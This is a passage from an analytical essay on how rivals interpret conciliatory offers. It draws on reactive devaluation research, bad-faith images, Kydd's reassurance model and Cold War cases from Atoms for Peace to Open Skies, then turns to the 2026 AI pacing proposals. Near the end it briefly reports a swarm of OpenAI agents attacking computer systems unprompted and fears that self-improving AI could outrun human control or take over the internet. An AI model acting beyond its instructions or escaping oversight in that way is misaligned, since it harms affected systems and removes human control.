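The example so far leaves out the leader Soviet officials had most reason to fear, who wants the rival to accept because the terms would weaken it. Such a leader gains whether the rival accepts or refuses, so he always makes the offer. If all 800 of the leaders the official distrusts are like this, the official's confidence that the offer is sincere falls to 180 out of 980, or 18 percent. A generous-sounding proposal can therefore make even a fair-minded recipient slightly more suspicious. Eisenhower privately calculated that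 the atomic pool would improve the American position, which suggests that this fear was reasonable.

### Reactive devaluation

The psychologist Lee Ross and his colleagues coined the term "reactive devaluation" for the tendency to rate a proposal lower because an adversary made it. Their best-known evidence is a 1986 survey of American pedestrians. The researchers described a plan to halve the two superpowers' long-range nuclear weapons immediately and eliminate the rest over roughly fifteen years. They told some people that the plan came from President Ronald Reagan, others that it came from a group of strategy analysts, and others that it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who had in fact proposed it.

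When people believed Reagan had written the plan, 90 percent thought it was either even-handed or good for the United States. That share was 80 percent when they believed the analysts had written it, and 44 percent when they believed Gorbachev had (Ross 1995, *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*).

Some of the 46-point gap could be sound inference rather than prejudice. Few pedestrians could have worked out what the cuts would do to the nuclear balance, but they knew that a Soviet leader was unlikely to suggest something that hurt the Soviet Union, so they could infer something about the terms from who had proposed them. It is harder to justify going from "this is good for them" to "this is bad for us". That follows only if one side's gain is always the other's loss, which is unlikely to be true of an agreement to avoid nuclear war.

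Ross and his colleagues also ran a study at Stanford, where students wanted the university to sell its investments in companies doing business in apartheid South Africa. The researchers described two compromise plans and told different groups that the university was about to adopt one or the other. Students tended to see whichever plan was on offer as the smaller concession. This result is harder to explain as inference, because both plans came from the same institution and the students could read what each involved. A cynical student might still have reasoned that the university would pick whichever plan required less of it.

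The psychologist Ifat Maoz and her colleagues, Ross among them, later tested the effect in an ongoing conflict. *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) reports three studies. In the first, Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan lower when they thought it was Palestinian. In the second, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought the other side had written it. The third examined whether people understand a plan's terms differently depending on the author.

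In Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower limited the contributions of nuclear material only by "elementary prudence". A friendly reader could take this as a sensible safety margin, and a hostile one as permission for Washington to give almost nothing. Both readings were logical, and clearer terms would have left less room for either.

A proposal's authorship doesn't affect everyone on one side of a conflict in the same way. When Maoz and colleagues attributed a proposal to a dovish Israeli government, Arabs and Jewish hawks thought it relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish doves did not. The American and Israeli studies are also not fully independent, since Ross took part in both. In a related experiment, *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction to a concession*, Israeli Jews read a news report about a concession by their own side. Their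 opinion of it depended on whether they read that the Palestinians had accepted or rejected it. An adversary's approval can apparently affect how people judge a proposal even when the adversary didn't write it.

Pedestrians and students are imperfect stand-ins for the Soviet leaders, who had physicists and generals to assess an offer. With expert advice, leaders should rely less on who made an offer when judging its terms. The advice would do less to correct a leader's mistaken view of the adversary's motives.

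### The bad-faith model

The political scientist Ole Holsti found a more stubborn disbelief in Eisenhower's own secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. *The belief system and national images* (Holsti, 1962) starts from the idea that leaders act on their image of a situation, whether or not it is accurate. For his case study, Holsti analysed 434 documents containing Dulles's public statements about the Soviet Union.

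Holsti coded whether Dulles described the Soviet Union as hostile or friendly, strong or weak, succeeding or failing, and good or bad. When Dulles thought Soviet policy had become less hostile, he also tended to think the country had become weaker and less successful. His opinion of its basic character hardly changed. When Moscow announced in May 1956 that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men, for example, Dulles attributed the cut largely to economic need and told reporters he would rather have the men standing guard than making atomic bombs.

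Political scientists call this pattern the inherent bad-faith model. An observer who holds it takes hostile acts at face value and treats conciliatory ones as signs of weakness or trickery. In the earlier example, the observer decides that an insincere government is as likely as a sincere one to make any given concession, so a equals b and the observer's belief doesn't change. Even a large concession can't help, because the observer will conclude that the other side must be in serious trouble.

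If Soviet concessions came from weakness, as the model assumes, then American pressure must be working and the sensible response is more of it. A Soviet leader who cut his army in the hope that the United States would reciprocate would instead face more pressure.

Dulles could have been partly right about the troop cuts, since the Soviets could have had both economic and peaceful motives. He also had a reason not to praise Soviet restraint in public, because doing so would have made it harder to get money for defence from Congress. Ullrich, in *American Perceptions of Destalinisation*, finds that Eisenhower and Dulles changed their perceptions of the Soviet Union in 1956, three years after Stalin's death. The change was slow, but it shows that their minds were not completely closed.

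The Soviet leadership probably had a similar image of Washington. The political scientist James Richter argues that both governments believed accommodation would encourage the other to demand more, and that this belief hampered negotiations. Eisenhower had the same worry about Stassen's plan in May 1955. Two governments that believe this can both want an agreement and still refuse to take the first step.

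### Whether costly signals persuade the sceptics

A concession may fail to persuade a suspicious audience even when it requires a large sacrifice. Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Rathbun tested this in *The Price of Peace* (2020), with two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Iranian concessions that required such sacrifice mainly increased trust among people who had needed reassurance least, so they left Americans more divided. The researchers attribute this to motivated scepticism, the habit of questioning information more closely when it conflicts with what one already believes.

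This is good evidence that the audience matters, but it's weaker evidence of bias than it first appears. Suppose everyone agrees that a sincere government is three times as likely as an insincere one to make a particular concession. A listener who at first thinks there is a 40 percent chance the government is sincere goes up to 67 percent after seeing the concession. One who starts at 5 percent goes up only to 14. The gap between them grows from 35 points to 53, although both have followed Bayes' rule exactly. To show bias, researchers would have to find that sceptics gave the same evidence less weight, not just that their percentages moved less.

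The same caution applies to an experiment on broken promises. In *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, Takei (2025) asked 1,515 American adults to imagine a massive military build-up by either China or Japan in the 2030s. Takei told some of them that the build-up went against that country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. Respondents then rated, from 1 to 4, how likely they would be to believe the country's future commitments.

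News of the broken commitment lowered China's score by 0.40 points and Japan's by only 0.16. The share of people who thought they would probably believe each country's future promises fell by 18 percentage points for China and 5 points for Japan, though the fall for Japan was not statistically significant. Takei had predicted the difference from research on group bias, which suggests that people blame a rival's bad conduct on its character and an ally's on its circumstances.

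But unequal starting levels of trust could produce some of the difference here too. If a breach is three times as likely from an untrustworthy country, it would lower trust in an ally from, say, 90 percent to 75, and trust in a rival from 50 percent to 25. Americans may also have had good reasons to read the two build-ups differently, since Japan would probably be arming alongside the United States.

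### How Americans and Chinese read each other

Trust between the American and Chinese publics is low. The Pew Research Center (2025) found that 77 percent of Americans had an unfavourable view of China, down slightly from 81 percent a year earlier. In *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues found that only 17 percent of Chinese people considered the United States a friend in the spring of 2025, but most wanted Beijing to combine cooperation with containment. In later surveys reported in The Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity*, the Chinese public similarly saw the United States as a threat with which China could potentially cooperate. People with these views might accept a limited deal with a country they distrust, provided it didn't depend on trust.

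*The Elusive Consensus* (Lin and Ralston, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on how American officials read Chinese signals. In December 2022, Lin and Ralston surveyed 1,931 members of the American public and 1,270 foreign policy experts, including 255 current or former policymakers, about the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building ports, railways and other infrastructure abroad. Everyone read that the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, had called concerns about the initiative overstated. One group read only this, and the others also read one of three arguments. Everyone rated the threat to American interests on a scale from 0 to 6.

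| Wang's argument | Main effects on perceived threat |
|---|---|
| China is waiving and restructuring African debt | Down 0.50 among think-tank researchers |
| The programme benefits everyone, including the United States | Down about 0.53 among Republican, security and East Asia experts |
| The United States invests in Africa too, so it is only fair that China can | Up about 0.23 among policymakers and the public |

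None of the arguments reassured the policymakers, who had also been the most worried group at the start. This fits the bad-faith model, but the sample was small. The 255 policymakers were divided among four versions, so only about 64 read each one, and the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The debt relief was also presented to them as a claim by a Chinese minister. A sceptical official might have wanted proof that the loans had been cancelled before counting the relief as a cost to China.

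The other two results are hard to explain with a pure cheap-talk theory. China gives up nothing by talking about mutual benefit, yet such talk reassured some experts about as much as the debt relief reassured think-tank researchers. The appeal to fairness also required no sacrifice, so the theory predicts no effect, but it made people more worried. Lin and Ralston suggest that Americans who don't see China as an equal may hear a demand for equal treatment as a challenge to American primacy. If so, they learned something from the statement that Wang did not intend.

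Chinese respondents are likely to react differently to the same word. In another survey, The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade*, people expected the United States to treat China as an equal trading partner. An offer on equal terms could therefore please one public and unsettle the other before either considered what the terms would do.

Experiments on Chinese respondents have mostly covered trade and technology, so they are only indirect evidence of how people would judge an offer about weapons or security. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) reports three experiments in China in which American protectionism reduced support for international trade. Parallel experiments on technology cooperation gave the same result. One reason was a wish to retaliate against the United States specifically. *How promise-breaking in trade rhetoric shapes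 attitudes toward bilateral US-China trade cooperation* finds that talk about military affairs and human rights also affects opinions of trade deals.

It may be reasonable to judge a government's offer on one subject by its conduct on another. A tariff is some evidence of how a government uses its advantages, even if it is little evidence of whether that government would honour an inspection agreement. A wish to retaliate, by contrast, can make people reject a deal that they believe the other side would keep.

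### Telling inference from bias

The cleanest test would give the same recipient identical terms from two authors, with enough information to work out what the terms would do. If the recipient still rated the terms very differently depending on the author, bias would be the better explanation. The recipient might reasonably still doubt that an adversary would keep its word, so researchers would need to ask about the terms and about compliance separately. The 1986 survey kept the terms fixed but didn't supply that information or ask the two questions separately.

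Historians can't run that test on Khrushchev, but they can check whether a government's answer changed when the terms did. They can also check whether it treated opposite events as evidence of hostility, which would be inconsistent. If silence or a refusal would have counted as evidence of hostility, an offer or an acceptance has to count as at least slight evidence against it. In the earlier example, an offer raised belief to 22 percent and silence lowered it to 11.

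By these standards, Soviet behaviour in the 1950s looks more like reasoning from evidence than bias. Moscow changed its answers on both the atomic agency and the inspection flights when the terms changed, and its main objections were largely sound. The Communist newspapers that mistook the pool for a new Baruch Plan showed some prejudice, but even an unprejudiced Soviet leader could have rejected both of Eisenhower's original offers.

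The events of 1955 come closest to a natural experiment on the American side, because the Soviet proposal of 10 May contained many of the West's own terms. Moch's disbelief is what reactive devaluation would predict. The comparison isn't clean, though. Bias may have made it easier for Washington to withdraw those terms in September, but doubts about inspection could have led an unbiased government to withdraw them too.

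## Concessions that changed a rival's mind

Repeated offers do little to convince a suspicious rival, but a single concession can do much more if few insincere leaders would make it. Political scientists use the term "reassurance" for convincing a rival that one does not intend to exploit it. Both superpowers tried it during the Cold War, with mixed results.

### How large a concession has to be

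In the earlier example, a concession that only 10 percent of insincere leaders would make raises the Soviet official's estimate that the American leader is sincere from 20 percent to 69 percent. A second, independent concession of the same kind would raise it to about 95 percent. Even at 69 percent, it makes sense for the official to accept a deal whose possible loss is twice its possible gain.

It is hard to find a concession that clearly separates trustworthy governments from untrustworthy ones. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that it is possible if trustworthy governments are more willing to take risks for mutual cooperation. Both kinds lose if the other side exploits a concession, but an untrustworthy government also gives up its own chance to exploit the other side, so it loses more by conceding. There should therefore be a concession small enough for a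 trustworthy government to risk but too large for an untrustworthy one to accept.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) presents Kydd's model as a two-round game. In each round, two governments decide at the same time whether to cooperate.

| Outcome of a round | Value to a sincere government | Value to an exploitative one |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits the other's cooperation | 1 | 2 |
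| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| The other exploits its cooperation | −1 | −1 |

The values in the opening round are multiplied by α, so a small α means little is at stake at first. Let s be the probability each government assigns to the other being sincere. Suppose sincere governments cooperate in the opening round and exploitative ones don't, so that the opening move reveals whether a government is sincere.

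A sincere government that cooperates gets 2α now and 2 later from a sincere partner, and loses α to an exploitative one. If it holds back, it gets only α from a sincere partner, who then stops trusting it. Cooperating is worth the risk when

s(2α + 2) − (1 − s)α ≥ sα

which, if s is below one half, means α ≤ 2s / (1 − 2s).

An exploitative government can take 2α from a sincere partner immediately. Or it can pretend to be sincere, accept α now and take 2 in the next round, at the risk of losing α if its partner is exploitative too. It gives up the pretence when

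2sα ≥ s(α + 2) − (1 − s)α

which means α ≥ 2s. An opening concession is therefore both affordable and convincing when

2s ≤ α ≤ 2s / (1 − 2s)

| Chance that the other side is sincere | Smallest convincing stakes | Largest stakes a sincere government will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Some range of opening stakes always works, however low the trust. Kydd uses this result to answer the "offensive realists", who hold that governments can never be confident of each other's intentions and have to assume the worst. But the range shrinks quickly as trust falls. At 10 percent trust, the opening stakes have to be between a fifth and a quarter of the later ones, and no government can measure the value of a concession that precisely.

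Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, mostly undergraduates, who played for money. As Kydd predicted, pairs of sincere players cooperated most in the second round when the opening stakes were moderate. At the lowest stakes, sincere players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative opening moves, so cooperating was weak evidence of sincerity. At the highest stakes, their share rose to nearly 85 percent, but many sincere players were too cautious to cooperate.

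Trust mattered more than the theory predicts. When players had only a one-in-three chance of meeting a sincere partner, pairs of sincere players still failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at moderate stakes. The players were students playing for about a dollar, so the results may not apply to governments, but Yoder and Haynes had deliberately chosen conditions that favoured cooperation. The theory seems to identify correctly which concessions work best but overestimate how often they work.

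### What a leader can afford to give up

A government may also have no concession that is both convincing and safe. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that when defence is easier than attack, all governments have reason to acquire defensive forces, so having them doesn't reveal their motives. Only a large concession would, and that can leave the government that makes it vulnerable. In Montgomery's view, a government can safely reveal its motives only if offensive and defensive forces can be told apart and neither has the advantage.

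Being far ahead lets the leader give up more weapons safely, but makes it harder to reassure the rival. Suppose again that the leader has 1,000 warheads and the rival has 100. The leader needs 300 to destroy the rival's force in a surprise attack, but only 50 to retaliate if the rival attacks first. It could give up 40 warheads, or even 400, and still be able to attack. An exploitative leader would lose nothing it needed, so the rival would learn very little from the concession.

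Let L be the leader's stock, A the number it needs to attack and M the number it needs to retaliate. A gift g removes the option of attack but keeps the leader safe if

L − A < g ≤ L − M

Here the leader would have to give up more than 700 warheads to convince the rival, and could safely give up as many as 950. The rival can't safely do anything similar, because giving up more than 50 would leave it unable to retaliate. So superiority allows the leader to make a gesture that is both safe and convincing, but it also makes small gestures nearly worthless as evidence. If the leader needs 400 warheads to be sure that enough would survive an attack, however, it can safely give up only 600, which is too few to convince the rival.

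A government can sometimes keep its offers from being dismissed as propaganda by giving up forces useful mainly for attack, or something politically valuable.

### The Austrian treaty of 1955

The Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and France had occupied Austria since 1945. In April 1953, a month after Stalin's death, Eisenhower said that a peace treaty with Austria was one way the new Soviet leaders could show they were sincere. In early 1954, Molotov refused to withdraw Soviet troops before a settlement on Germany. A year later Moscow dropped that condition, and on 15 May 1955 the four powers signed a treaty restoring Austria's independence.

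When Soviet leaders withdrew their troops from Austria, they gave up a military position in central Europe and a bargaining chip over Germany. "Who would evacuate troops if he wanted to attack?" Khrushchev asked afterwards. The withdrawal also required him to repudiate one of Stalin's policies, which was risky for leaders whose authority came from Stalin's system. The Austrians could watch the troops leave, so nobody needed aerial photographs to verify the withdrawal.

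Eisenhower had set the Austrian State Treaty as a test for the Soviet Union, but when Moscow signed it, his administration decided that the test had been too easy. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen 2021), a study of how American officials read Soviet signals, finds that they dismissed the treaty as a manoeuvre to keep West Germany from rearming within NATO. Dulles called it the most significant action since the Second World War, but attributed it to Soviet weakness. Eisenhower suspected that Moscow wanted an excuse to move back into Austria later.

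Bowen argues that officials look for a risk to the foreign leader personally, as well as a loss to the country. A leader who angers generals or party rivals has something to lose if the policy fails. American officials did not think Khrushchev was taking such a risk over Austria, although he was fighting Molotov about it at the time.

There were also better reasons for doubt. Western troops left Austria too, although Bowen describes the Soviet withdrawal as unilateral and quotes the political scientist Deborah Larson's judgment that Moscow "conceded on all the disputed issues". Austria also became neutral, which kept it out of NATO. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, had warned that a neutral Austria would weaken the alliance's defences. A Soviet leader who wanted to divide NATO could have signed the same treaty, so signing it was only moderately strong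 evidence of peaceful intentions.

The treaty helped bring about the Geneva summit, since Western governments could hardly refuse to talk to Soviet leaders who had just satisfied one of the West's main conditions. It had more effect on what American officials were willing to discuss than on what they believed.

### Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. He made the promise in a speech at American University in Washington, in which he also asked Americans to reconsider their attitude to the Soviet Union.

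His approach resembled GRIT, the programme of conciliatory steps that the psychologist Charles Osgood had set out in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). Under Osgood's scheme, a government announces a modest step in advance, invites the rival to respond, and carries out the step on schedule whether or not the rival has promised anything. The rival must be able to see that the step has happened, and no step may weaken the government's ability to retaliate. If the rival responds, the next step can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the government resists that move but keeps the offer of further steps open.

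A series of unilateral concessions avoids two of the problems with Eisenhower's offers. The rival can see whether the leader is sincere before it signs anything, and the two sides don't have to agree on what counts as an equal trade between unequal arsenals, because each decides how much to give. One small step may prove little, but the evidence builds as the steps grow, because a government that means to exploit its rival becomes less likely to continue.

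In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni traced what followed. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and Moscow soon stopped jamming most Western broadcasts. On 15 June Khrushchev welcomed the speech and said the Soviet Union would stop producing strategic bombers. Five days later the two governments agreed to set up an emergency communications link, the "hotline". On 5 August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In October Kennedy approved sales of American wheat to the Soviet Union.

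Kennedy had chosen a limit that each side could check from outside the other's territory. Explosions in the atmosphere release radioactive debris, which aircraft and ground stations can detect from far away. The ban therefore needed no inspectors and exposed neither country's bases. Underground tests could be mistaken for earthquakes, and the negotiators left them out because Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many inspections to allow.

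But Kennedy gave up very little. The United States had completed a large series of atmospheric tests in 1962, and Etzioni pointed out that its scientists still needed time to study the results. Khrushchev likewise lost little by giving up bombers, since missiles were replacing them. In Kydd's terms, an exploitative leader could easily have made either gesture. Both countries also kept testing underground, so the agreement did not end the competition to build better weapons.

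Khrushchev had already agreed to receive American and British negotiators in Moscow when Kennedy announced the talks in his speech. The Cuban crisis had also badly frightened Khrushchev, and he was quarrelling openly with China. The speech probably made an agreement faster and easier to defend at home, but it is weak evidence that a small concession can win over a hostile government.

### Gorbachev's troop cuts

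By 1988 the Soviet Union had many more troops and tanks in Europe than NATO did. On 7 December that year, Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would give up some of this advantage without waiting for a treaty.

In *Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session (Excerpts)*, Gorbachev (1988) said the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people within two years. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them by 1991. In total, it would withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from those three countries, along with assault landing units and the forces that help an army cross rivers under fire.

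These choices partly meet Montgomery's condition. Tanks can defend as well as attack, but an army that plans to stay where it is has little use for assault river-crossing units. Gorbachev could also safely give up conventional forces because he kept a nuclear arsenal large enough to deter an attack. According to Bowen, the cuts went 20 percent beyond the most Western governments had demanded in negotiations.

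Gorbachev took a considerable risk at home. The National Security Archive (2018) has published Soviet records showing that he planned the cut of half a million troops with a few advisers and never gave the full Politburo the numbers. He also refused to publish the Soviet military budget, telling the Politburo that his new foreign policy would "go to hell" if the world learned that Moscow spent more than twice as much as Washington on defence.

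The cuts astonished the CIA. Douglas MacEachin, one of its senior analysts of the Soviet Union, told senators that anyone who had predicted them a week earlier would have been called crazy. NATO's spokesman called them "a step in the right direction", according to a news report in Papers Past, and said the alliance would seek larger reductions. Margaret Thatcher and the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, responded more warmly.

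President-elect George H. W. Bush was not convinced. He ordered a review of policy towards Moscow, and in January 1989 his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said publicly that Gorbachev was interested in "making trouble within the Western alliance". Bowen finds that both men understood Gorbachev's message and accepted that he might be sincere. But they thought he had taken such risks that his opponents might remove him and reverse his policies.

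Doubt about whether Gorbachev's policies would last is different from the doubt in Kydd's model, which is about whether he was sincere. Suppose Bush was 90 percent sure that Gorbachev was sincere but saw only a 50 percent chance that his policies would last. He would then put the chance of a lasting change at 45 percent. A leader who angers his own generals may prove his sincerity but also make it less likely that he will stay in power long enough to keep his promises. In September, a presidential directive therefore asked for changes in Soviet forces and institutions that would be very hard to reverse.

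American intelligence reported in October 1989 that the withdrawals were proceeding as promised. That autumn Gorbachev also let Communist governments in eastern Europe fall without sending in troops, a far larger concession than withdrawing six tank divisions and almost impossible to reverse. Bowen dates the change in Bush's own view to his meeting with Gorbachev at Malta in December. The two men got on well, but the Berlin Wall had already opened, and events probably did more than personal warmth to change Bush's mind.

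The National Security Archive argues that Bush wasted at least a year in which the two countries could have cut their arsenals much further. The archive is right that the career analysts who saw a lasting change in Soviet policy understood Gorbachev better than Scowcroft did. But it was reasonable to fear that Gorbachev might lose power. Soviet hardliners tried to remove him in August 1991, and the archive counts the military's anger over the cuts among the causes.

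### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

After the coup failed, Bush had a new reason to act quickly, because the Soviet Union was breaking up and thousands of small nuclear weapons were spread among its republics. On 27 September he announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. He also took American strategic bombers off alert and asked Moscow to respond in kind.

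Bush telephoned Gorbachev before the announcement, and Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992* describes Gorbachev's reaction as somewhat cautious but positive. Eisenhower had given Khrushchev no such warning in 1955. On 5 October, eight days after Bush's speech, Gorbachev replied with similar measures. If Moscow carried them out, it would destroy almost 75 percent of its tactical nuclear warheads, according to the CIA's *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (1991). The Soviet navy would also move as many as 2,800 warheads into central storage, according to another CIA passage published by the National Security Archive.

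Experts have called this exchange the "most spontaneous and dramatic reversal" of the nuclear arms race, as quoted in History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016). It was much quicker than START, the treaty on long-range weapons that Bush and Gorbachev had signed that July after nine years of negotiation.

The two governments saved time by leaving out verification. Neither sent inspectors to count the warheads the other destroyed, so the exchange exposed nobody's secrets, but each side had to trust the other's reports. The CIA expected the Soviet measures to take at least several years and doubted whether Gorbachev could carry them out. American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its pledges.

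The American offer is the closest of these cases to Eisenhower's because it came from the stronger side. But it left the main American advantage intact. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended*, a single Trident missile submarine, of a class the offer did not affect, could still destroy the fifty largest Soviet cities within half an hour. The short-range weapons had also lost much of their purpose once Soviet armies began leaving central Europe. Even an exploitative American president could have given them up, especially if he expected a larger Soviet cut in return.

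Gorbachev may have answered Bush for reasons that had little to do with American sincerity. The CIA thought he responded quickly because Soviet officials gave nuclear security a high priority. Both governments wanted the warheads out of unstable republics, and Bush's announcement let them act together without a long negotiation.

### Whether the recipients were already willing

Khrushchev in 1963 and Gorbachev in 1991 replied the fastest, and both already had their own reasons to settle. Eisenhower and Bush were offered larger concessions, but neither was looking for the kind of settlement offered, and both responded with suspicion. This suggests that a concession may work mainly by giving a rival who is already willing to settle an opportunity to do so.

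A rival can want an agreement and still distrust the other side, though. Kydd's theory describes this situation, in which a concession can be decisive. The theory doesn't imply that a concession will work in what Evangelista calls Deadlock, where one government prefers the arms race to the agreement on offer. So the success of 1963 doesn't refute the objection, but Kennedy's speech may still have mattered even though Khrushchev was willing to talk.

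Bush's change of mind during 1989 is better evidence because it follows one sceptic over time. He began the year expecting a propaganda campaign and ended it ready to work with Gorbachev, who had by then kept his promises and made larger concessions. The case is still ambiguous, because the Soviet Union was weakening all year, which left Bush with less to lose if he was wrong about Gorbachev. He could have become more cooperative without becoming much more trusting.

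### Open Skies returns

In May 1989, Bush revived Eisenhower's plan for inspection flights in the same speech in which he said Moscow had to earn a new relationship. He presented the plan as a test of Soviet openness and extended it to the allies on both sides. This time it led to a treaty, which members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed in Helsinki on 24 March 1992.

| | Eisenhower's plan, 1955 | Open Skies Treaty, 1992 |
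|---|---|---|
| Flights | No stated limit | Annual quotas; up to 42 over the United States, and 42 over Russia and Belarus together |
| Sensors | No stated limit | Cameras able to resolve objects of 30 centimetres, with separate limits for infrared and radar |
| Aircraft | Each side's own, in practice | The observer's own, unless the host chose to supply one |
| Pictures | Each side kept what it took | The host received a copy, and any member could buy one |
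| Military blueprints | Full exchange | None |

The treaty opened the whole of each country's territory, including military bases, and hosts could restrict a flight only for air safety. But its other rules limited how much a country exposed. A quota capped the number of flights Russia had to accept each year, and no country could demand more flights than it was willing to receive. The sensors could tell a tank from a lorry but were much poorer than those on the best spy satellites. Members also had to use sensor types that were commercially available to all of them, so a country with advanced technology couldn't use the flights to learn far more than its neighbours.

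The host also had the right to supply the aircraft, which addressed the fear that an observer might hide extra equipment on board. If the observer used its own plane, the host could inspect it first and send its own personnel on the flight. Observers had to submit their route at least a day in advance, which gave the host time to cover or move something small, but not to hide an airfield or an armoured division. Shared pictures were most useful to the smaller members, which had no satellites and could now check for themselves what a larger neighbour was doing.

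Khrushchev would still have had reason to refuse these terms in 1955, because photographs with thirty-centimetre resolution would have been sharp enough for targeting his few bomber bases. By 1992 secrecy about airfields no longer protected Russia from a first strike. American satellites had been photographing its bomber bases for three decades, and Russia had thousands of warheads, some on submarines and mobile launchers that an occasional flight could not track.

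Soviet negotiators were still asking for tight restrictions in 1990, and the talks stalled. The talks succeeded only after the failed coup of August 1991 and the end of the Soviet Union, when the new Russian government wanted Western help and had less interest in guarding Soviet secrets. The better terms made the treaty easier to accept, but they probably would not have been enough without these political changes.

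The treaty came into force in 2002, and the two countries that had first discussed it both left within twenty years. The United States left in November 2020, complaining that Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory on the Baltic, and near its border with Georgia. American allies stayed and could still photograph Russia, but Russia could no longer fly over the United States. Russia demanded guarantees that the allies would not pass their pictures to the United States, did not get ones that satisfied it, and left in December 2021.

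## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI and China's response

In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called on the leading AI developers to slow down and on Washington to seek China's cooperation. Two days later a Chinese state newspaper called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Eisenhower had kept his calculations about American advantage to his diary and secret memoranda, but Amodei published his own alongside the offer.

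### What Amodei proposed

People were already alarmed about AI that week. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction, as Mok (2026) recounts in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. Four days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, which he feared could outrun human control. The second was a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

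His remedy was pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the capabilities of frontier AI improve. Companies would go on training models but would take the time to make each one safe, and outsiders would check that they had. The plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the same continuing access that its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
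2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible".

Judging by the summary in Parekh (2026), *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, Amodei did not expect much from the third step. He considered four possible agreements with Beijing. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons seemed feasible. A global body could test models before release, but it would be hard to give it any power. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the SALT nuclear arms agreements, was barely possible, and a full pause was unlikely any time soon.

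By that evening Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the essay. Puel (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA* that Amodei had changed his mind since January, when he thought a slowdown was impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless. Puel adds that no AI laboratory had promised unilateral measures of this kind before, but considers them modest.

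### The terms on China

Amodei argued that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead "over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party" (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If they slowed by more, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead, which "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" (quoted and criticised in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). He reasoned that the Chinese projects would either take risks with AI that American companies were trying to prevent or, if nothing went wrong, be able to dominate democracies militarily.

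Amodei therefore wanted a larger lead. He argued that Washington should "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). It should also stop smuggling, prevent Chinese companies from renting computing power in data centres abroad, and act against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If all this worked, he expected it to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Chinese readers could find that sentence in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026).

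Amodei kept these terms in his follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November. He restated the third step as coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Most of the essay is about American legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he also backed the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. All three concern controls on chips or the equipment for making them.

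Anthropic had been asking for such controls for some time, so a Chinese official had more than one essay from which to judge its intentions. Testifying for the company in the Senate in December 2025, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let the Communist Party close the gap. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* described the task for democracies as largely not squandering their advantage. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that the company was again urging tighter controls in July 2026, two months before the offer.

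### How large the lead is

The United States has slightly better AI models than China and far more compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run them.

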